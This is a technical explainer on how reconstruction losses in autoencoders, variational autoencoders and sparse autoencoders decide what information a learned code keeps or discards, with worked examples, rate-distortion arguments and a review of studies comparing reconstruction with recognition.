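# What reconstruction objectives teach models to treat as signal and as noise

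## What reconstruction training is and why it must discard something

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output through a limited internal code. Engineers train it with a reconstruction objective, which scores the network by how closely its output matches its input, so nobody has to label the data. People usually want the code rather than the copy, since other programs can use this compressed description to recognise objects or steer a robot. More recently, researchers have used autoencoders to examine what other neural networks have learned. A code too small to hold everything about the input loses some information, and the training objective largely determines which information it loses.

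In the textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) describe an autoencoder, built for a robotics task, that left a ping-pong ball out of its reconstruction of an image. The task depended on the ball and its position, but the autoencoder had limited capacity, and its training had not made the ball worth encoding. The same robot could handle baseballs, which are larger.

### Encoder, decoder and bottleneck

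In an autoencoder, an encoder f turns an input x into a code h = f(x), and a decoder g turns the code into a reconstruction x̂ = g(h). Training adjusts both to make the difference between x and x̂ small.

Perfect copying would be useless, because a network could achieve it without learning anything about the data. The textbook's chapter *Autoencoders* describes a thought experiment in which a very powerful encoder gives each training example a serial number as its code, and the decoder uses that number to look up the example and reproduce it exactly. This does not happen in practice, but it explains why designers add a bottleneck, which is any limit on the code that forces the network to discard information. The code may have few dimensions or few bits, or it may have many units of which only a few can be active at once.

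The usual measure of difference is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between input and output over all n numbers in the input:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Every pixel has the same weight in this sum. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, suppose a ball covers 12 pixels and differs from the table behind it by 0.5. Leaving the ball out adds 12 × 0.5² / 10,000, or 0.0003, to the loss. Getting the lighting of the whole scene wrong by 0.02, which a person might not notice, adds 0.0004. If the code has room for only one of the two, the loss is lower when it stores the lighting.

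The chapter *Representation Learning* in the same book explains that, under pixel MSE, a cause of the image counts as salient only if it significantly changes the brightness of many pixels. Small or low-contrast features may therefore not qualify as salient. The chapter cites work by Lotter and colleagues in which networks trained with MSE to generate human heads often left out the ears, because ears are about as bright as the skin around them.

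For a model of this kind, "signal" is whatever lowers the loss enough to be kept in the code, and everything else is noise. The course notes in MIT's *Representation Learning* describe a good representation as one that drops noise and redundancy and keeps the information "we care about". That is a fair description of the goal, but MSE has no term for what anyone cares about. Whether the ball counts as signal depends on how many pixels it covers, so the same ball would become signal if the camera were close enough.

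### Explained variance, noisy codes and probes

Raw MSE depends on the scale of the data, so researchers often report explained variance, the share of the variation in the data that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (MSE of the reconstruction) / (MSE of always guessing the average input)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. High scores can be misleading. If the mean squared difference between the pixels in the example above and their average is 0.03, a reconstruction that is perfect except for the missing ball scores 0.99.

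When the simplest autoencoders, those with a linef decoder and a code smaller than the input, are trained with MSE, they learn the same subspace as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) argues that reconstruction more generally devotes a model's capacity to the part of the data that explains the variance, and that the features learned there can be poor for recognising what is in an image.

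A variational autoencoder (VAE) limits how much information its code carries by adding noise. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes a common design in which the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code. The decoder receives z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for how far the distribution of z departs from a fixed one, typically a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. A code number that doesn't depend on the input can match that curve exactly and incur no penalty. Information about the input therefore stays in the code only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

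Kingma and Welling found that early in training, when the reconstruction term is weak, a variational autoencoder (VAE) can settle into a state where its code carries no information about the input, and then have trouble leaving it. One remedy is to start with no penalty on the information in the code and raise its weight slowly. Another, called "free bits", exempts a set minimum of information from the penalty.

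Researchers use linear probes to find out what a code still contains. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes the code as input and learns from labelled examples to predict some property, while the network under study stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. For the robot's autoencoder, a probe could test whether the code distinguishes images with a ball from images without one.

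A probe can detect only information that a linear classifier can extract, so when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a more complex form. A probe can also succeed without the network having learned anything, because the information is already in the input. When Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

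### Activations, features and superposition

An autoencoder can learn to rebuild a neural network's activations in the same way it rebuilds the pixels of an image. A network's activations are the vector of numbers that each layer computes for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Single neurons, the individual entries of a network's activation vector, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature here is a direction in activation space that someone proposes as the network's representation of one property. When several properties are present, the activation vector is roughly the sum of their directions, each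 scaled by how strongly the property is present.

That definition leaves open which directions count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and did not fully commit to any. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property a human can understand" excludes properties that a network may have found but people have not. They worked with the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular.

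A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. When directions are only nearly perpendicular, an active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because they are seldom active together.

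Elhage and colleagues showed this in a model that is itself a small autoencoder. It squeezes n artificial features into m dimensions by h = Wx and rebuilds them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

- When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
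- At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the least important.
- At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

"Most important" has a precise meaning here, and it matters for everything that follows. The experimenters wrote the importance of each feature into the loss by hand:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The weight Iᵢ makes an error on one feature add more to the loss than the same error on another. Ordinary MSE has no such weight. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeats the set-up with all features equally important and still finds a regime in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions but discards some. Trained toy models also operate close to the limit of their capacity, according to *Spectral Superposition* (2026). It is less certain how far these results carry over to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues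 themselves called this "very unclear".

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, its activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, and the researcher has to work out which ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It is an autoencoder trained on activations, with many units of which only a few may be active at once:

code: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

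reconstruction: x̂ = W f(x) + b

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

Here x is the activation vector, and σ is a function that keeps the code non-negative and mostly zero. S is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets its weight. Each unit of the code is called a latent and is a candidate for a feature of the network. The matching column of W is the latent's direction, and the directions together form the SAE's dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active per input.

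The code is usually much longer than the input, so the bottleneck is the limit on how many latents may be active. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

There are four common ways to impose that limit:

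- L1 penalises the sum of the latents' activations, which also shrinks the activations that remain.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the k × n largest values across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU switches a latent off below a threshold learned for that latent, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

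Each of these choices builds in an assumption about the data, which *Priors in Time* (2025) works out formally. TopK fixes the number of active latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that their BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. BatchTopK also lets researchers choose the average L0 in advance, whereas reaching a chosen L0 with JumpReLU takes trial runs. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*, partly to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for every SAE it reports, replacing the batch comparison with a fixed threshold after training.

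Whichever form a researcher picks, a direction gets a latent if that lowers the squared error enough under the sparsity limit, whether or not the network uses the direction, as with the ping-pong ball. A good score by itself proves little. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of them active at a time, could rebuild every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, but its dictionary would have no structure.

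### Two questions to ask of a trained model

Any model trained by reconstruction discards some information, and we can work out much of what it discarded from the loss, the training data and a few probes.

The features an SAE finds may not be the network's own. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They stayed agnostic, but took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. A feature could instead be an artifact of the loss, meaning that its form comes from the training objective and the data, not from anything the network learned or used.

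"The network's own" is too vague to check as it stands, so it needs tests. Three are practical:

1. The feature depends on training. If an SAE finds it just as readily in a copy of the network with random weights, the network did not learn it.
2. The feature recurs across runs. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, should find it again, and a feature that also turns up in a separately trained network has a stronger claim.
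3. The feature affects the output. Changing the latent's value and passing the result through the rest of the network should change what the network produces, in a way that fits the proposed meaning.

Bricken and colleagues noted an advantage of the third test. A standard SAE learns only from activations, not from their effect on the network's output, so a test of that effect uses evidence the SAE could not have fitted during training.

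## Working out from the loss what will be discarded

An engineer can predict much of what the code will discard from the loss and the training data, before training starts. The prediction is exact for linear autoencoders. Deep networks sometimes discard more than predicted and sometimes less, but the prediction gives a baseline to compare them with. It is based on variance, the average squared distance from the mean along some direction in the data, because squared error is measured in the same units.

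### Linear autoencoders keep the directions that vary most

A linear autoencoder with n inputs and a code of p numbers multiplies the input x by a matrix B to get the code, then multiplies the code by a matrix A to get the reconstruction, x̂ = ABx. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) worked out the whole error surface of this network.

Their answer depends only on the covariance matrix of the data, which records how each pair of inputs varies together. The eigenvectors of that matrix are the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. The eigenvalue λ of each is the variance along it. The best linear autoencoder projects every input onto the p components with the largest eigenvalues, and its average squared error, summed over the inputs, is the total of the eigenvalues it dropped:

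error = λₚ₊₁ + … + λₙ

Suppose the data have four components with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. A code of two numbers keeps the first two components, leaving an error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The code explains 20/21.25, or 94%, of the variance, but it is useless for a task that depends on the fourth component.

Training again from a different random start won't change which components the network discards. Baldi and Hornik proved that a linear autoencoder's error surface has no local minima apart from the global one. A network that keeps the components with variances 16 and 1 and drops the one with variance 4 is at a saddle point, where some small change to the weights lowers the error. They conceded that gradient descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle point, but thought it unlikely in practice.

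Retraining from a different initialization can change what each number in the code represents, but the loss still determines what the code contains as a whole. For any invertible matrix C, the decoder AC and the encoder C⁻¹B give exactly the same reconstructions as A and B. The two code numbers in the example can therefore be any two linearly independent combinations of the first two components.

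The same result gives a quick test of whether the code is likely to discard a particular property, and it needs only the data. The test is to subtract the average of the images that lack the property from the average of those that have it, then measure what share of the difference's squared length lies within the top p components. If the share is 5%, the squared distance between the two averages will be a twentieth as large in the code as in the images. A low share suggests that the property may be lost but doesn't prove it, since a probe can still find a small gap if little else varies in the same direction.

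### Dividing a fixed number of bits among components

Counting the numbers in a code is a crude way to measure its capacity, because a single number of unlimited precision could hold any amount of information. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, counts bits instead. The "rate" is the number of bits per input and the "distortion" is the error, here the squared error. For a Gaussian variable (one that follows a bell curve) with variance σ², the smallest rate that brings the average error down to D is

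R = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

when D is below σ². Otherwise the rate is zero, because guessing the mean every time already gives an error of σ². Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter of what it was.

That is enough to allocate bits among the four components with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. With no bits, each component's error equals its variance. The first bit goes to the first component, where it reduces the error most, from 16 to 4. Two components now have an error of 4, so each gets one of the next two bits, which lowers its error to 1. After these 3 bits, the errors are 1, 1, 1 and 0.25. Three more bits, one for each component with an error of 1, bring every error to 0.25.

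| Level | Bits for each component | Total bits | Error on each component | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |

The general rule has the name reverse water-filling. For a level θ, which depends on the total number of bits, each component i gets

bits = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ)), leaving an error of min(σᵢ², θ)

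*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) describes bit allocation as water rising to a level θ over a landscape where each component's height is its variance. Components below the water get no bits, and those above it get more bits the higher they rise. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) cites this rule as a classical result and finds that the best allocation is qualitatively different when the output must also meet a constraint on realism.

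Plain squared error gives a sharp cut-off. If the cut-off is a variance of 1, a component with variance 1.1 gets a fraction of a bit, and one with variance 0.9 gets none.

Natural images have a few very strong components and many weak ones, so the rule predicts an uneven code. In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces with pixel squared error as the reconstruction loss. They found that the encoder was precise about a few numbers in the code and left the others noisy. Because this loss treats every pixel alike, the variance of the data alone determines which directions get the bits.

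### The cut-off in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder has no explicit budget of bits. Its level comes from a setting that is easy to overlook. The usual decoder outputs a predicted image and assumes that the real one differs from it by Gaussian noise, with the same variance s² on every pixel. That assumption puts s² into the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² / (2s²) + β × (information penalty)

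The optional weight β equals 1 in the standard version. A large s² makes the penalty on squared errors small relative to the penalty on information, so the code carries less information.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that the best linear VAE matches probabilistic PCA, a version of principal component analysis with a noise term. If the designer fixes the noise variance s², the model cannot learn components whose variance is below s², because it treats that variation as noise. The code numbers for those components then carry no information about the input, which researchers call posterior collapse.

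Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derived the exact condition for any β. The best solution keeps a component only if its variance is greater than β × s². With β = 1 and s² = 1, a linear VAE trained on the four-component data keeps the components with variances 16 and 4 and drops the other two. Their solution gives an average of 2 bits of information for the first component and 1 bit for the second, with an error of 1 on each. These values match the first row of the table above, so β × s² is the water level in the linear case. Lucas and colleagues noted that many public implementations leave s² at 1, which has a very different effect on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 than on pixels scaled from 0 to 255.

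Both kinds of bottleneck drop the weakest components, but a code with too few numbers leaves the rest intact, whereas a high β × s² shrinks them.

Deep networks roughly follow the rule. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 code numbers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and counted a code number as collapsed if its information penalty was under 0.01 for at least 99% of images. With s² fixed at 10, about 90% of the code numbers collapsed. The share fell to 27% at s² = 1, 3% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, the pattern was less regular, with shares of 81%, 3%, 33% and zero at the same four settings.

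Wang and Ziyin tested the theory more directly with nonlinear VAEs that had five code numbers. The five strongest components of MNIST have values of 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57. With s² = 1, the theory therefore predicts that the code will lose one component each time β passes one of these values, and lose the last at about 5. The code did collapse completely at around β = 5. As β rose toward that point, the generated digits became blurrier and more alike, and beyond it the model produced the same image every time.

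One remedy is to let training adjust s² along with the weights. Lucas and colleagues considered this necessary for a full code, and in the linear case it turns the collapsed solutions into saddle points that training can leave. It worked less well in their deep networks. An MNIST model that started with s² = 10 ended with 74% of its code numbers collapsed, and one that started at 0.001 ended with 27%, although the two finished with similar noise variances (1.32 and 1.21). Wang and Ziyin showed that, even in linear models with a learned s², the standard VAE collapses completely on some datasets. Avoiding this for every dataset requires a β below 1. It seems safer to compare the final value of s² with the variance of whatever the task needs than to assume that training has found a good value.

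Wang and Ziyin also argued that losing some components can be desirable because it removes noise from the data. That is true when the weak components are noise, but we cannot tell from their variance alone whether they are.

### What a small, rare object adds to the loss

The ping-pong ball can now go through the same calculation. Take a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, 4,096 in all, containing a ball that covers 4 by 4 pixels and differs from its background by 0.8. Erasing the ball adds

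16 × 0.8² = 10.24

to the summed squared error. An error of 0.05 on every pixel adds 4,096 × 0.05², which is also 10.24.

If only one training image in 100 has a ball, never drawing the ball adds 10.24 to the loss on that image and nothing on the other 99, an average of 0.1024 per image. An error of only 0.005 on every pixel, about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, adds the same amount.

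The general rule follows from treating the property as a pattern that is either present or absent. Let a² be the squared error from omitting the pattern when it is present, so that a is its size, and let p be the share of inputs that have it. The variance it contributes is

variance = a² p(1 − p)

For the ball, a² is 10.24 and p is 0.01, so the variance is 0.1014. This is slightly less than 0.1024, the expected error from always leaving the ball out, because the best output for a decoder with no information about the ball includes it in every image at 1% of its real contrast.

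The effects of small size and rarity multiply. Halving the ball's width leaves it with a quarter of the pixels, so a² falls to a quarter. Also halving its frequency reduces the variance to roughly an eighth of the original. A property can therefore fall far below the level even when it is only moderately small and moderately rare, and neither would attract notice alone. The factor 1 − p matters for very common properties. A ball that appears in 99% of images has the same variance as one that appears in 1%, but in the first case the model is likely to fail by drawing a ball in the few images that don't have one.

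So far the ball has always been in the same place. A robot needs to know where the ball is, and a moving ball is harder for a linear code to capture. Suppose the image is divided into 256 cells of 4 by 4 pixels, and every image has a ball in one of them, with each cell equally likely. The total variance is still about 10.2, but it is now spread over 255 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 0.04 in each. A change in overall lighting with a typical size of 0.05 per pixel has almost the same total variance, 10.24, all in one direction. A linear autoencoder can eliminate the error from lighting by storing one number, but it would have to store 255 numbers to reduce the error from the ball by the same amount. A nonlinear encoder could in principle store the ball's row and column in two numbers, if training finds that solution.

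The formula assumes that the property varies independently of everything else in the image, which is often false. If the ball appears only when a bright lamp is on, a code that keeps the lighting also contains some information about the ball. The decoder may then reconstruct the ball even though the code holds nothing specific to it. This would fail if the ball appeared with the lamp off.

### Why the output blurs what the code leaves out

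The ghostly ball is an instance of a general fact about squared error. Suppose the code leaves several possibilities open for some pixel, and the decoder outputs the value c. The expected squared error is

(variance of the possibilities) + (their mean − c)²

The decoder can change only the second term, which is zero when c is the mean. So the best output under MSE is the probability-weighted average of everything the input might have been.

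That average may be something that never occurs. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) gives an example in which a signal takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and an observer sees it with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added. If the three values are equally likely and the noisy reading is 1, the best estimate is about 0.5, which the signal never equals. Averaging plausible images likewise turns an edge that might be in any of several positions into a gradual change in brightness, and fine texture into an even grey.

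A decoder could instead pick one of the possibilities at random and draw it sharply, but this would increase the squared error on average. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) includes a proof that sampling from the possibilities in proportion to their probability gives exactly twice the expected squared error of outputting their average. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, outputting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 either way. Outputting 0 or 1 at random is right half the time and gives an average squared error of 0.5.

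Suppose the code narrows the ball's position down to 16 of the 256 cells. Drawing a ball at a sixteenth of its contrast in each of the 16 gives an expected error of 9.6. Drawing no ball gives 10.24. Drawing one sharp ball in a randomly chosen cell of the 16 gives 19.2, nearly twice the error of leaving the ball out, because a misplaced ball adds error both where it is drawn and where it should have been.

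Blurring and vanishing objects therefore have the same cause, which is uncertainty about where an object is. A large object with an uncertain outline looks blurred, while a small object with an uncertain position is spread too thinly to see. Blur in a reconstruction can be a useful sign of what the code has lost, but only for objects large enough to leave a visible smear.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

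The level depends on capacity. It falls when more bits are available, and the model then keeps weaker components, such as the third component in the table. A larger model trained with the same loss may therefore keep a property that a smaller one drops, so a forecast of what will be discarded needs to specify the capacity.

Extra capacity helps only if the model learns to use it. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues, 2026) studied autoencoders that replace each code vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. A codebook with K entries allows log₂ K bits per vector. In an image model called VQGAN, raising K from 1,024 to 65,536 left the reconstruction error the same, and the codes varied along only two directions at every size.

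Zhao and colleagues explain this with reverse water-filling applied during training. Weak components take longer to learn. If the codebook is active from the start, the strong components grow and raise the water level while the weak ones are still below it, and the weak ones then stop developing. In a simulation with 64 components whose variances were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a budget of 10 bits left a code with three effective dimensions, whereas reverse water-filling on the same variances would keep 16.

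Zhao and colleagues addressed this by training an ordinary autoencoder first and introducing the codebook later. With a long enough warm-up, the VQGAN codes used 17 to 19 directions, and larger codebooks again gave better reconstructions. They also applied water-filling to the variances of the code at the point when they introduced the codebook. The number of components above the water level was a fairly accurate upper limit on how many the finished model used. The theory assumes linear networks and Gaussian data, and they describe the match with real models as qualitative.

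In the other direction, reverse water-filling can be much too pessimistic about rare features. It gives the right number of bits for Gaussian data, and for a given variance no other kind of data needs more. A rare feature is far from Gaussian, since it is usually exactly zero and occasionally large. Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, analysed a signal that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise follows a bell curve. One way to encode it is to record first where the non-zero values are and then what they are. The second part costs bits only when there is a value to describe, so the average rate is at most

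H(p) + p × (bits for a Gaussian value)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the average cost of recording whether the value is zero. With p = 0.01 and an allowed error of a tenth of the variance, this comes to about 0.10 bits per value. A Gaussian signal with the same variance needs 1.66 bits, some 17 times as many. Most of the 0.10 bits goes on saying where the non-zero values are, and Chang proved that for rare signals and small errors there is almost no way to reduce it.

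This changes the prediction for the ball that always appears in the same place, in 1% of images. Recording whether it is there takes 0.08 bits per image, averaged over many images, and reduces squared error by 0.10, or about 1.25 per bit. At water level θ, giving slightly more bits to a Gaussian component that already has some reduces the error by about 1.39θ per bit. So the ball is the better use of bits once θ falls to about 0.9, whereas the Gaussian rule would leave it out until θ reached 0.10.

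The difference is even greater for the ball that can be in any of 256 cells. A code that treats its 255 directions as Gaussian components needs about 420 bits to cut the error to a tenth, while naming the cell takes 8 bits and leaves no error.

Whether a trained autoencoder finds such a code depends on its design. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose code units each output +1 or −1 on Chang's kind of data. They proved that with a linear decoder, gradient descent ends at the same error as it would on Gaussian data, however rare the non-zero values are. With half as many code units as inputs, for example, the error is 68% of the variance at every level of sparsity. Adding a suitable nonlinear function after the decoder provably lowers the error, and a decoder with several layers lowers it further. Experiments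 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, showed similar effects.

Every unit in an ordinary bottleneck is active on every input, so none can be active only when a rare feature is present. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few latents are active at once, and a latent for a feature found in one input in 10,000 takes up one of those places only on that input. Other latents can use the place the rest of the time. This is the main reason to expect sparse codes to keep rare features that an ordinary bottleneck drops.

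## Testing whether what rebuilds an image also identifies it

Variance predicts which components a code will keep, but testing whether a task needs those components requires labels. Balestriero and LeCun ran this test for image recognition in *How Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (ICML 2024). They found that the components of photographs that matter most for reconstruction are the least useful for recognising the subject. Later work has found the reverse for some other tasks.

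### One code for two tasks

Balestriero and LeCun started with a linear encoder V. Its code for a set of images X goes to both a classifier W and a decoder Z, and the loss adds the classifier's error on the labels Y to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖WVX − Y‖² + λ‖ZVX − X‖²

At λ = 0 the best solution is ordinary least-squares classification, and as λ grows it approaches principal component analysis. If the best encoder were the same for every λ, a model trained only to reconstruct would lose nothing as a classifier. None of their datasets met that condition, so they defined a measure of how close each one comes:

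alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²

Here YᵀY is a table with a row and a column for every image, containing 1 where two images belong to the same class and 0 elsewhere. Each column of P lists every image's score on one principal component, and Pₖ contains only the columns for the k strongest components. The measure is the share of the class structure that a linear classifier can recover from the k-number code that is best for reconstruction, and it equals 1 when all of that structure is recoverable.

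Suppose a dataset has four images, which are a bright scene with a ball, the same scene without the ball, and a dark version of each. Brightness changes more pixels than the ball does, so it is the first component and the ball is the second. If the classes are "ball" and "no ball", alignment is 0 when the code has one number and 1 when it has two. If the classes are "bright" and "dark", alignment is 1 with just one number.

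On real datasets, alignment depended on what the images contained and how finely the labels divided them. For images without backgrounds, alignment was already high when the code had a fifth as many numbers as the input. Alignment was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but 10 classes instead of 100. On TinyImagenet, which has more varied photographs in 200 classes, alignment grew only in proportion to the size of the code, and full alignment required a code as large as the image.

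These are linear calculations. Balestriero and LeCun proved that they also hold for a sufficiently powerful nonlinear encoder if the decoder is linear. With other decoders, the proof covers only the start of training, so testing deep networks required experiments.

### Recognising images with components removed

In the main experiment, Balestriero and LeCun removed some principal components from every training and test image, then trained a small convolutional network from scratch to classify what was left. On TinyImagenet, the network reached 45% accuracy with the strongest components, which accounted for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the weakest, which accounted for only 20%. The strongest components hold mostly coarse patches of light and colour, which are often not enough to identify an object.

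The two subspaces overlap, since 90% and 20% add up to more than 100%. Both networks received the middle components, which hold about 10% of the variance. One network also received the strongest components, with 80% of the variance, and the other received the weakest, with 10%. The network that received the weakest components scored 10 points higher.

The comparison is still uneven. A few components account for most of the variance in photographs, so the bottom subspace has many more dimensions than the top one. "Uninformative" is also too strong a word for the top subspace, because random guessing among 200 classes would be right only 0.5% of the time.

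Balestriero and LeCun repeated the test on other datasets, removing different amounts of variance. The weak components gave higher accuracy except on datasets without backgrounds.

### Why the useful components come last

In a linear network, gradient descent learns each component at a speed roughly proportional to its variance. A component with a variance of 0.25 therefore takes about 64 times as long to learn as one with a variance of 16. In natural images, variance falls steeply across components, so those with the lowest variance take a very long time to learn.

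Balestriero and LeCun looked for the same pattern in deep autoencoders by comparing reconstructions with the original images, component by component, throughout training. The networks learned the strong components first and the weak ones much later, long after the reconstructions had started to look good. An engineer who judges progress by eye may therefore stop training too early.

They think this explains why masked autoencoders, which see part of an image and predict the rest, need to train for so long. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the models' codes are still becoming more useful for classification after 1,600 passes through the data.

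### Equal error, unequal accuracy

Weak components add so little to the squared error that two models can have the same error even when one model's code identifies the subject much better. Balestriero and LeCun showed this by training pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One model in each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other also had a classification loss on its code. At the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. There was also a gap with nonlinear probes, so the plain autoencoder had not simply stored the same information in a form that a linear probe misses.

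The better model was trained with labels. The experiment shows that low reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful code, but it does not measure how much two models would differ if both were trained on reconstruction alone.

In *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, a Brown University thesis supervised by Balestriero, Ghandikota extended the comparison by training 586 masked autoencoders on Imagenette with different encoders, decoders, learning rates and weights on a classification loss. Some of the loss weights were negative, which pushed the encoder away from the labels. Among models with nearly equal reconstruction error, probe accuracy varied by 56 to 65 percentage points, depending on the architecture. The rank correlation between error and accuracy was weak, between −0.23 and 0.19.

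Most of that variation also came from the labels. Models with a positive weight on the classification loss ended at about 73% to 75%, while those with a zero or negative weight ended at about 9% to 11%, no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The result for models trained only to reconstruct is surprising, because Balestriero and LeCun's plain autoencoder reached about 50% on the same classes.

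The way the probe was trained might explain the result. The classification loss trains a linear probe together with the encoder. If the reported accuracy comes from that probe, a weight of zero on this loss would leave the probe untrained, and a negative weight would train it to misclassify, whatever the code contained. A cleaner test would train many models on reconstruction alone and then fit a new probe to each.

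Ghandikota also suggests how codes with equal reconstruction error can hold different amounts of class information. A nonlinear decoder's output hardly changes when the code moves in certain directions, so whether the encoder stores class information along those directions has almost no effect on the loss.

### Running the test on another task

The same method works for any property with labels, such as whether an image contains a ball:

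1. **Project.** Compute the principal components of the training images, then make one copy of the dataset with only the strongest components and another with only the weakest. It is worth trying a split with no overlap, and one with the same number of components on each side.
2. **Retrain.** Train the same classifier from scratch on each copy and on the full images. If it can find the property only in the weak components, a small reconstruction code will probably lose it.
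3. **Probe.** Train the autoencoder, freeze it, and fit linear and nonlinear probes for the property.
4. **Compare at matched loss.** Repeat the training with different random starts and settings, and compare probe accuracy among models with the same error on new images. If accuracy varies widely, reconstruction error is no guide to which model to use.

The first two steps need no autoencoder, so an engineer can carry them out before choosing one.

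Probing only the encoder's last layer can make a model look worse than it is. Yang, Li and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, 2025) found that the most useful features in a masked autoencoder with 32 encoder blocks appeared as early as the 20th. They suspect that the decoder was too small, so the later encoder blocks were helping to produce pixels.

### Tasks that suit reconstruction

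Handwriting gives the opposite result from photographs, because almost everything that varies in the image is ink. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, ran the projection test on six collections of handwritten lines in five languages. They kept the same share of the variance in both copies, which avoids one of the problems with the TinyImagenet figures. A text recogniser trained on the strongest components performed nearly as well as one trained on the full images, while one trained on the weakest components failed almost completely.

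Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza then trained six models with the same encoder design, five without labels and one, SigLIP, with access to the transcriptions, and fitted a text recogniser to each frozen encoder. The two models that reconstruct pixels got 5.5% and 8.7% of characters wrong. The other four, which compare or predict codes, got between 10.6% and 19.2% wrong. With a tenth of the labels, the best reconstruction model got 8.8% wrong, a lower error rate than any of those four had with all the labels. The researchers trained each model only once, at a single size, and tested only Latin script.

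Even in photographs, the result depends on the task. Yang and colleagues trained a large masked autoencoder called Pixio on 2 billion web images and compared it with DINOv3, a leading model trained to match codes. With both encoders frozen, Pixio estimated distances in indoor scenes more accurately, with an error of 0.268 against 0.320. DINOv3 did better when a linear probe was used to identify the subjects of ImageNet photographs, but it had an advantage because its training data included ImageNet.

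A larger code also reduces the mismatch because it has room for the weak components as well as the strong ones. Balestriero and LeCun concluded that the capacity needed grows with image resolution and background complexity.

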